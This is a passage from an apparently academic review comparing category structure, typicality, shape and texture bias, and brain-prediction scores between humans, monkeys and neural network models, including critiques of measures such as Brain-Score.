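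Typicality differs from membership. A penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird, while a bat isn't a bird. Membership can also come in degrees. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) found that people are more certain that a dress is clothing than that a sticking plaster is. But graded typicality doesn't prove graded membership. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they agree that a number is either odd or not.

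Categories also differ in how general they are. "Chair" is at the *basic* level, "furniture" at the more general *superordinate* level and "kitchen chair" at the more specific *subordinate* level. Rosch and colleagues (1976) found that people can list few features that all furniture shares, many that all chairs share, and only a few more for kitchen chairs. The basic level is therefore informative without being very detailed, and people normally use it to name a picture. They tend to call a robin a "bird", for example, but they use the subordinate name for an atypical bird such as a penguin.

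### Forty language models and 1,049 words

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with the ratings that Rosch, McCloskey and Glucksberg collected, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They sorted the words' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, using *k-means*, a method for finding clusters whose members lie as close as possible to their cluster's average. They then scored the clusters' overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

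The vectors that enter a model's first layer scored about 0.45 on average, and those from each model's best layer scored about 0.55. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word the same vector in every sentence, did about as well as modern models.

Most language models matched human judgments of typicality only weakly. For each item, such as "robin", Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for its category's name, "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, while most models built to generate text, such as Llama, stayed below 0.15. In the layers that best separated the categories, the correlation was even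 weaker than for the input vectors. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure inside them.

However, distance from the word "bird" may be a poor measure of how typical a bird is for a model. The vector for "bird" has to serve for every use of the word, including "bird flu" and "early bird", and nothing in training rewards a model for putting it in the middle of the vectors for birds. A model could also represent typicality in a form that this measure misses. Suppose a layer has one unit for typicality and one for something else, with "bird" at (1, 0), "robin" at (1, 3) and "penguin" at (0.2, 0.1). The typicality unit ranks the robin well above the penguin, and a probe could recover this ranking perfectly. Yet the penguin has the higher cosine similarity to "bird", at 0.89 compared with 0.32 for the robin.

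The comparison is also uneven because Rosch asked people a question, while Shani and colleagues did not ask the models one. Partly for this reason, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about similarity in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They argue that nobody has a general method for finding which part of a model holds its knowledge of meanings, so comparing activations across families of models is unlikely to be fair. Models further trained to follow instructions agreed with people significantly more than models without that training. But the researchers tested similarity among 128 objects, so their results don't show whether a model would rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin.

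The weak correlations are therefore good evidence that plain distance in these models doesn't follow typicality, but much weaker evidence that the models lack information about typicality. The same applies to the near-zero correlation that Bolik and colleagues found when they compared words by their shared sparse features.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also report that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds two costs:

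*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β · (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*i* in *c*</sub> ‖**e**<sub>*i*</sub> − **ē**<sub>*c*</sub>‖²

*I*(*X*; *C*) = log<sub>2</sub> *n* − (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *n*<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n*<sub>*c*</sub>

Here *n* is the number of items, *n*<sub>*c*</sub> the number in cluster *c*, **e**<sub>*i*</sub> an item's vector and **ē**<sub>*c*</sub> the average vector of its cluster. The term *I*(*X*; *C*), called complexity, is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. With eight items, it is 0 if they form one cluster, 1 if they form two clusters of four, and 3 if each item is alone. The other term is the spread of items around their cluster's average, weighted by β, which Shani and colleagues set to 1. A low *L* means few, tight clusters. In every model, the k-means clusters had a lower *L* than the human categories.

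Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models favour compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help with flexible reasoning. But they measured the spread of the human categories in the model's space, and k-means is designed to find the clusters with the least spread in that space. For example, if four animals were represented only by a number for time spent in water, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 5 and seal at 6, two-cluster k-means would group the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, and the human categories "bird" and "mammal" would have more spread.

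| Clusters | Complexity | Spread | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin; bat and seal | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Robin and bat; penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Sorting the animals into birds and mammals looks wasteful only because the space's single dimension is time in water. In a space built from people's own judgements, the human categories might have much less spread. The balance between the two terms also depends on scale, since multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the spread by 100 and leaves the complexity unchanged. The finding shows that the models' clusters differ from human categories, as the overlap score of 0.55 had already shown, but it doesn't establish that people and models are pursuing different goals.

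### Mammals at right angles to animals

Language models may also encode which categories contain which others. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the models do so with right angles. At its last step, a language model has a vector **l** for the text so far and a vector **g** for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The probability of a word *y* is proportional to e<sup>**l** · **g**(*y*)</sup>.

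Suppose that adding a vector **a** to **l** makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. Then "dog" doesn't become more likely relative to "cat", so **a** · **g**(dog) must equal **a** · **g**(cat), and the same is true for every other animal. Words for other things must all share one lower value, which Park and colleagues set to zero by their choice of origin. They then give each such vector a length that depends on the gap between the two values, and prove that the step from a category to one of its subcategories is perpendicular to the category's own vector. For example, if *animal* is at (2, 0, 0), *mammal* at (2, 1, 0) and *bird* at (2, 0, 1), the step from *animal* to *mammal* is (0, 1, 0). Adding this step to **l** changes what kind of animal the model will mention, but not whether it mentions an animal.

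Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma, a small language model from Google, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated vectors for 957 WordNet categories from 80 per cent of each category's words, and the remaining words mostly had about the predicted values. The difference between the vectors for a parent category and its child was also roughly perpendicular to the difference between those for the grandparent and parent. They later extended the tests to LLaMA-3.

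If the theory held exactly, a penguin would score as high as a robin on the *bird* direction, so that direction would carry no information about typicality. It would encode category membership well, but typicality ratings don't measure membership. Park and colleagues expect some scatter in real models, but in no particular direction. A model could still encode typicality elsewhere.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this method produces right angles almost everywhere. Park and colleagues *whiten* the vectors before measuring angles, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening pushes words apart, and in a space with 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma's, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. The same code produced similar right angles for categories made of random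 words, for an untrained model, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

A meaningless grouping of words can pass the test. If the vectors for "spoon", "Tuesday" and "gravel" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the three words are treated as a category, the category's vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If "spoon" is then treated as a subcategory, the step from the category's vector to "spoon" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the category's vector. The right angle appears because "spoon" helped to determine both vectors.

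Park replied with a test that removes this overlap by estimating the vectors from separate sets of words. The right angles remained with the model's real word vectors but disappeared when the vectors were shuffled. This answers the objection about nested categories well, since real animal words evidently share something that random words do not. The test is less helpful for the related claim that *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* form the corners of a triangle, because almost any three vectors form one.

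The remaining structure may have a simple source. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the strength of association as 1.967e<sup>−1.235*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of steps. Applied to just four of the words, the formula gives:

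| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1.97 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tree | 0.17 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bird | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.17 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.97 |

Word2Vec in effect builds its vectors from the main patterns, or eigenvectors, of such a table. The pattern that separates plants from animals has a strength (eigenvalue) of about 2.10, while those that separate flower from tree or bird from fish have 1.80. Broad distinctions therefore account for more of the variation than fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this holds for larger category trees under mild assumptions, and find the same order in Word2Vec and in Gemma's word vectors. On this account, the hierarchy in Gemma is real but requires no special mechanism.

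All of this concerns the vectors for single words at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names made of several pieces, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players, and extends the search to such names and to the middle layers.

### Teaching vision models the broad distinctions

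Vision models often lack the upper levels of the hierarchy. A standard vision transformer may put lizards near plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Their remedy, *AligNet*, retrains a model on simulated human judgements:

1. Take a large vision-language model as a teacher, and fit a matrix to its vectors so that they predict people's odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects, including how divided people are. The teacher reached 61.7 per cent, against a noise ceiling of 66.7.
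2. Sort the photographs of ImageNet into clusters by the teacher's vectors, and repeatedly draw two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set of three, have the teacher give a probability *p* that each possible pair is the most similar.
4. Retrain another model, the student, so that its own probabilities *q* approach the teacher's. The error is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero only when they are equal. A penalty keeps the student's weights close to their old values.

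To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, a dataset they call *Levels*. Some sets of three pictures came from broadly different categories, some came from a single category, and some tested whether people and models distinguished one category from another. A model scores a point when it chooses the same picture as the majority of people, and guessing gives 33 per cent.

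| Kind of choice | Before (%) | After (%) | One person against the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Distinctions within a category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Category boundaries | 70.4 to 93.7 | Up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

One widely used type of classifier did barely better than guessing on broad distinctions, even though networks trained with labels were excellent at detecting category boundaries. Its training can explain this, because it requires the classifier to separate lizards from everything else but not to place them nearer to fish than to fruit.

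On broad distinctions, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than people did. Models can exceed the human figure because Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated it by comparing each person with the majority of the others and averaging the results. If four people out of five choose the lizard, those four agree with the majority of the rest and the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80 per cent. A model that also chooses the lizard scores 100 per cent. Individual quirks lower a person's score, but a model trained on the pooled choices of thousands of people can learn what most of them would choose. The noise ceiling for the original THINGS choices is an upper limit, because there a model has to predict what individuals chose, quirks included.

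The retrained models also became uncertain about the same choices as people. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In a further study, every participant sided more often with the retrained model when it disagreed with an unaligned one.

These results show that ordinary vision models can represent a human-like hierarchy, but not that they would learn one on their own, because the teacher passed human choices on to them during retraining.

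### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Much cruder training has a similar effect without any similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to sort the ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. They made the classes by running the photographs through an existing network and finding the direction along which its vectors varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction gives two classes, splitting them again along the direction with the next most variation gives four, and a third split gives eight.

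A network trained from scratch on eight such classes, taken from CLIP, matched the THINGS similarities better than the same network trained on 1,000 classes. The eight-class network also did better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP. The advantage held for 82 per cent of the 1,854 objects.

Mehta and Bonner ruled out several explanations:

- *The type of network.* Three modern designs gave the same pattern.
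- *The amount of data.* Networks with coarse classes and only 10,000 pictures did better than the 1,000-class network with the whole collection.
- *Any coarse classes would do.* Classes based on raw pixel values led to a worse match with brain recordings than no training at all.
- *Knowledge hidden in CLIP.* Eight handmade classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also beat the 1,000 classes on similarity, though by less than those from CLIP.
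- *Coarse training merely discards detail.* Keeping only the main directions of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the coarse network's match with the brain.

The experiment shows that human-like similarity can arise with little supervision, since each label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a choice among 1,000 classes. It doesn't show that such similarity arises from pictures alone, because the classes were handmade.

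The success may also depend on how the comparison works. As an earlier section explained, a model can reach a fairly high correlation just by separating broad groups, and training on eight broad classes encourages this. Mehta and Bonner found an advantage within every group of objects, such as animals or food, but they compared each object's distances to all the others, so the distances between groups still affected the result. Matching objects without their names, as Takahashi and colleagues did, would be a stricter test. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising particular kinds of thing must require further learning.

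Most of this evidence is about distances, which do not by themselves show that the networks have human categories. Having the category *animal* involves treating animals alike for some purpose, including unfamiliar ones. AligNet offers some evidence of this. With one labelled picture per class, the retrained models classified new pictures better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. A human-like arrangement therefore makes human categories easier to learn. But human categories also have typical and atypical members, and people use them to draw conclusions about hidden properties, as the nine-year-olds did with the altered raccoon. Neither study tested for typicality or for such conclusions.

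### Monkeys and mammals

Three macaque monkeys learned to sort pictures on a touchscreen by dragging each one to one of two boxes. They received juice for each correct choice, but because they lack language, no one could tell them the rule. They reached about 90 per cent correct within six days when separating animate from inanimate things, and they learned to separate mammals from reptiles and amphibians about as quickly.

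In a larger test with THINGS photographs, the monkeys sorted between 75 and 93 per cent of new pictures correctly, so they had not simply memorised the training pictures. They did about as well on kinds of object that had never appeared in training. They could also sort silhouettes and cartoons in the animate task, and distorted fur textures in the mammal task. When the experimenters assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures of the same kinds. The monkeys learned from reward which grouping to use, but they evidently found some groupings much more natural than others.

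The networks' mistakes also followed something like typicality. The networks were nearly perfect on monkeys, people and padlocks, but poor on a coiled snake and on a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate. Pictures that were hard for the networks tended to be hard for people too, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.43.

This suggests that neither broad categories nor differences between good and bad examples require words. It doesn't show that a monkey has the concept *mammal*, which for people involves milk and ancestry as well as looks. The monkeys did badly when the rule depended on facts that are hard to see. They scored 46 to 64 per cent at separating fire-related things from water-related things, and were at chance at separating objects from Western and Eastern cultures. People sorted both almost perfectly. Networks trained only on images also struggled with these two rules, and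 CLIP did better. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and failures was closest to that of networks trained without captions, while people's was closest to that of networks trained with them.

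## Shape, texture and the prediction of brain activity

A network that relies on fur and paintwork could sort animals from vehicles as accurately as a person who relies on outlines. To find out whether a network uses shape or texture, researchers make pictures in which the two conflict.

### A cat in elephant skin

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2019. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used *style transfer*, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each of the 1,280 images combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. The *shape bias* of a person or a network is

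shape bias = *n*<sub>shape</sub> / (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>)

where *n*<sub>shape</sub> is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*<sub>texture</sub> the number that match the texture. The formula ignores answers that match neither.

People relied on shape about 95 per cent of the time, while networks such as ResNet-50 relied on texture in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, according to the summary in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by Doshi, Fel and colleagues. Many researchers had thought that networks recognise objects by assembling edges into shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also found that the networks' texture bias depends on training. When they repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the networks came to favour shape.

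Ordinary networks still tend to favour texture on this test. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the typical shape bias of these networks at 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that standard image encoders prefer texture, and that they shift markedly towards shape when language guides the training. But some networks now come close to the human level. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape bias of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights.

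Lu and colleagues got further with a far smaller network by imitating the way children's sight develops. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast and weak colour. The researchers altered the training photographs in the same way and gradually restored them over a training period that corresponded to 25 years of life. With 1.5 million photographs, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and recognised ordinary photographs slightly better than the standard network did. In these experiments, reduced contrast alone raised the bias to 0.73, while blur alone, the focus of earlier work, raised it only to 0.41.

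*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions the test itself. A network that gets the shape right in 8 per cent of the images and the texture in 2 per cent has the same shape bias as one that scores 80 and 20, so a rising score can mean that a network has got worse at recognising texture. The score also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Standard convolutional networks matched the shape in 4 per cent of images and the texture in 21 per cent when all their usual labels counted, but in 20 and 30 per cent when only the test's own categories did. Those averages would give a shape bias of 0.16 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. People have trouble with the images too. Their answers about the textures agreed at only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

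Kim and colleagues made new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. They scored a network by the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank it gives the right label among all possible answers. A network that ranks the right label first for one image and fourth for another scores (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score by this method, compared with 0.77 on the older test.

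This result doesn't necessarily refute the texture bias, because the two numbers measure different things. The new images contain no conflict between shape and texture, so they show how well a network can use each cue by itself. A network that can recognise silhouettes may still follow texture when the two disagree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also avoided conflicts in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture or colour and compared the effects on networks and people. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on *local* shape, meaning small pieces of form such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. Newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance.

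### Sixteen patches, two animals

A network that recognises a cat by the shape of its ear may not detect whether the ear is on top of the head. Doshi and colleagues tested for this with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to create 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network gets a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly. A network that ignores the arrangement gives the same answer twice and scores nothing, and random guessing gets about one pair in 81 right.

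| Network | How it learned | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets, which detect only small local features | Category labels | 1.4 to 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Category labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Images alone | 61.1 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with captions | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images with captions | 77.8 |

The best of the 86 networks came close to the performance of people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. In principle, a network might have used a shortcut, relying only on the seams between neighbouring patches. The BagNets' failure is evidence against this, because they can detect what happens at a seam and it hardly helped them.

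Several ways of raising shape bias had little or no effect on this score, including training on repainted photographs and *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the network. Across all the networks, shape bias and the score correlated at 0.64. A network's preference for shape over texture is therefore a poor guide to whether it registers how parts are arranged. Lu and colleagues found something similar with scenes whose elements together form a large hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named the shape 14 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for their own network. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their makers have since replaced, named it 15 and 21 per cent of the time, even when asked to look for a shape.

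To find out how the successful networks do this, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time. Attention is the only way information can pass between patches in a vision transformer. When each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones, the score barely changed. These interventions give causal evidence that DINOv2's score depends on long-range connections, especially in the middle layers. The transformer trained on labels depended much less on distant patches.

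Similarities between activations changed at about the same depth. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same patches had similar activations even when one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. In the late layers, two wolves made of different patches had more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches. In ResNet-50, shared patches affected similarity more than the animal did right up to the last layer.

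It is less clear why some networks learn to use arrangement. Doshi and colleagues suggest that it comes from training that rewards matching part of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for instance, learns to give a small crop of a photograph the same output as the full view. But DINOv2 and the caption-trained networks also learned from far more pictures than the transformer trained on labels. SigLIP's advantage of choosing among nine animal names, while most of the others ranked 1,000 labels that the researchers then grouped, can't explain much, because EVA-CLIP ranked the 1,000 labels and did just as well. How a network encodes position also matters. Versions of the label-trained transformer that use rotary encoding, which tracks where patches lie relative to one another, solved about half the pairs.

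### Broken lines and woven surfaces

People also combine parts that don't touch. In a field of short dashes at random angles, a few dashes that lie along a smooth curve stand out as a single line. Many theories of this ability, called *contour integration*, rely on sideways connections within early visual areas or on feedback from later ones. Fenil Doshi, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez of Harvard showed in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* that neither is necessary. They trained a feedforward network that could already recognise photographs to detect such curves. It succeeded if its units covered gradually larger areas of the image from layer to layer. Its sensitivity to curvature resembled people's only when the extra training used gently bending curves. The result weakens the argument that the brain must use feedback because people can do this task, but it doesn't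 show how the brain does it.

Texture has had less attention, and networks match people less well there than the phrase "texture bias" might suggest. The standard way to describe a texture with a network is the *Gram matrix*:

*G*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *F*<sub>*im*</sub>*F*<sub>*jm*</sub>

Here *F*<sub>*im*</sub> is the activation of feature detector *i* at location *m*. Suppose a detector for stripes outputs 1, 0, 1 at three locations. If a detector for red also outputs 1, 0, 1, the matrix entry for the two detectors is 2, and if it outputs 0, 1, 0, the entry is 0. The matrix records that the stripes are red but not where they are.

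de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed these matrices for 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, woven and blotchy. They then grouped the photographs by the similarity of their matrices and checked the groups against the human classes. The best of 12 convolutional networks recovered about 2.7 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 5.5. Sorting the photographs without error into only six or seven equal groups would give as much.

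This also affects how to interpret the cat in elephant skin. Style transfer created those images by matching Gram matrices, so their "texture" is texture as a network encodes it. If people see texture differently, they may have preferred shape so overwhelmingly partly because they found the textures hard to recognise.

### The argument from prediction

De Paolis and colleagues also tested whether networks with more human-like textures predict brain activity better, and found no significant correlation. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, the result is awkward for a common view that these networks are the best available models of human vision because they predict brain activity so well.

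The usual measure of that success is *Brain-Score*, a public ranking that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its neural part works roughly like this:

1. Show the same images to a network and to monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex.
2. For each recording site, find the weighted sum of one layer's activations that best predicts the site's responses to some of the images.
3. Use those weights to predict its responses to the other images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
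4. Correct for noise, since a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same image.
5. Combine the results for many sites in V1, V2, V4 and IT, the visual areas described earlier, with measures of how well the network matches behaviour.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) use one version of the noise correction. They divide the correlation between predictions and recordings by the geometric mean of their reliabilities, then square the result. If the correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 0.36/0.72, so the network explains 50 per cent of the variation that any model could explain.

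Such scores are used to argue that networks are the best models of human vision. The argument has three premises: networks predict responses in the visual cortex better than any rival, the model that predicts those responses best is the best account of what the cortex does, and monkeys' visual systems work much like ours.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues attacked the second premise in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with replies from other researchers. Their main objection is that features go together in photographs, so a network can predict a neuron by using the wrong one. Imagine a neuron that fires 10 times a second for animal shapes and twice for anything else, and a network with a unit that detects fur:

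| Picture | "Fur" unit | Prediction (2 + 8 × "fur") | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Car covered in fur | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The prediction is perfect on any set of ordinary photographs. Only an image that combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a furry car, shows that the neuron and the network respond to different things. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind for decades, varying one feature while holding the others fixed, and Bowers and colleagues argued that networks account for almost none of the results.

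In one such experiment, reported in *Feature blindness* (2022), Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović and Bowers taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects that differed in shape and in some other feature. People sorted by shape and often overlooked the other feature, even when it predicted the category better. The networks relied more on the other feature, even if earlier training had given them a shape bias. A high shape bias can therefore have different causes in people and networks.

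James DiCarlo and colleagues, including several creators of Brain-Score, replied that Bowers and colleagues had criticised the leading models without offering a better one. In their view, a theory of vision has to be a working model that makes predictions about any image, and a collection of small models, each built for one laboratory effect, would not meet that standard. They proposed adding more comparisons with people to the public benchmarks. This is a sensible way to settle particular disputes, but it doesn't justify the second premise, because the best predictor among existing models may still be wrong about how vision works. And if a ranking averages many tests on photographs with a few controlled experiments, a model can fail every controlled experiment and still rank near the top.

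Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Geirhos thought that both the hype and the gloom about neural networks were excessive, because networks change quickly and often soon overcome their limitations. They also wanted models to explain as well as predict. The history of shape bias supports their point about rapid change, since some networks now score almost as high as people. But networks trained on repainted photographs still can't solve the anagrams, even though they also gained a high shape bias.

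In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argue that these models need *severe* tests. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Predicting brain responses to photographs is not a severe test of whether a network uses the brain's features, because networks with quite different features also predict those responses well.

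Some neuroscientists have since made the tests harder. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had undergone adversarial training. The two predicted the responses of neurons in monkey IT to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each network to create images that should drive a neuron's activity up or down by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey. One network's images controlled the neurons much better than the other's. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes a related weakness in models of human brain areas. A change to an image too small to see could transform the response that a standard network predicted, but it barely altered the prediction of a network with adversarial training.

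Fitted weights complicate the comparison here too, as they did with similarity judgements. The human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and many networks have units that seem to do the same. Yet *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* found these units neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding areas. A regression can predict a face area's responses well from units that do not respond mainly to faces.

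Even the ranking of models can depend on how the recordings are split into training and test data. In research on language, GPT-2 and similar models had appeared to predict brain activity better than other designs, but that analysis had shuffled the data, which can put neighbouring, nearly identical moments into both sets. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* reports that the lead was no longer consistent when the test data came from unbroken stretches of the recordings.

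### Predicting the network from the brain

If a network resembles the visual cortex, activity in the cortex should predict activity in the network, as well as the reverse. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue for treating a network as if it were another animal. They look for the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's, then apply it in both directions between the network and the animals.

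A test that measures only how well a network predicts neurons can miss dimensions that the network has and the neurons lack. Suppose a monkey's neuron responds only to animals. The "animal" unit in the toy network from the first section predicts this neuron perfectly, so the usual score is perfect. In the other direction, the neuron predicts "animal" perfectly but accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in "sky" over the four pictures, and the usual score doesn't reflect this gap.

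*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) tested how well networks predict neurons in the IT cortex of macaques, and how well those neurons predict the networks' units. The test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and another 300 that showed the same objects in forms such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The networks that predicted the neurons well explained about 50 per cent of the variation in them, but many of those networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Kostousov and colleagues report that recordings from 168 sites in IT explained 12 per cent of the variation in the units of one layer of a ResNet-50 trained on images alone.

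The missing dimensions are unlikely to exist in IT neurons that nobody recorded. Although a few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of IT, an equally small sample from one monkey does predict the other's neurons. At most, the unpredictable units could resemble neurons that are rare in both animals.

Linear regression is a more serious worry. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because each unit's final non-linear step distorts the relation between the two copies' activity. Correcting for that step improved the predictions considerably. The same distortion may explain some of the apparent mismatch between brains and networks, though it would have to affect network units much more than neurons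 to produce the asymmetry.

Kohitij Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly by strategies that the brain may not use. But the network itself may not use the units that can't be predicted from brain activity. Disabling them would help to show whether it does. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a related study of 288 recording sites and 80 people, found that the tenth of a network's units that best matched the neurons predicted people's and monkeys' performance better than the worst-matching tenth. This suggests, indirectly, that the poorly matched units matter less. If so, a network may contain a part that resembles IT and a good deal that doesn't.

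Training can shrink the difference between the two directions. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty that concentrated their network's variation in fewer dimensions, and the share of it that the neurons explained rose from 12 to 29 per cent. They combine the two directions in one score:

*B* = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

*F* is the percentage of variation in the neurons that the network explains, and *R* is the percentage of variation in the network that the neurons explain. *B* rose from about 20 to 31. These figures imply that *F* fell from around half or more to about a third, so prediction became more symmetric partly because the network predicted the brain less well. In the abstract of *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Sabine Muzellec reports that training networks for several behaviourally meaningful tasks at once improved prediction in both directions. She still regards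 networks as the strongest hypotheses about how the brain works.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a successful model's behaviour and internal activity should differ from an individual's no more than individuals differ from one another. Whether a network could meet this standard may depend on what the animal is doing. In most recordings, the animals only look at pictures. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from two macaques both while they looked passively and while they had to tell objects apart. The 38 networks they tested predicted the neurons' responses slightly less well during the task, and the drop was much larger 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than in the first 100. By then, feedback from later brain areas, which a feedforward network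 lacks, has had time to arrive. Responses during the task were also better than those during passive viewing at predicting which pictures the animals would get right.

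## Whether text, images and brains lead to the same representation

A vision network starts from patterns of light, as an eye does, but a language model trained only on text receives no colours or sounds. Whatever it encodes about them must come from what people have written. Long before language models existed, philosophers were asking how much anyone could learn about a quality without sensing it.

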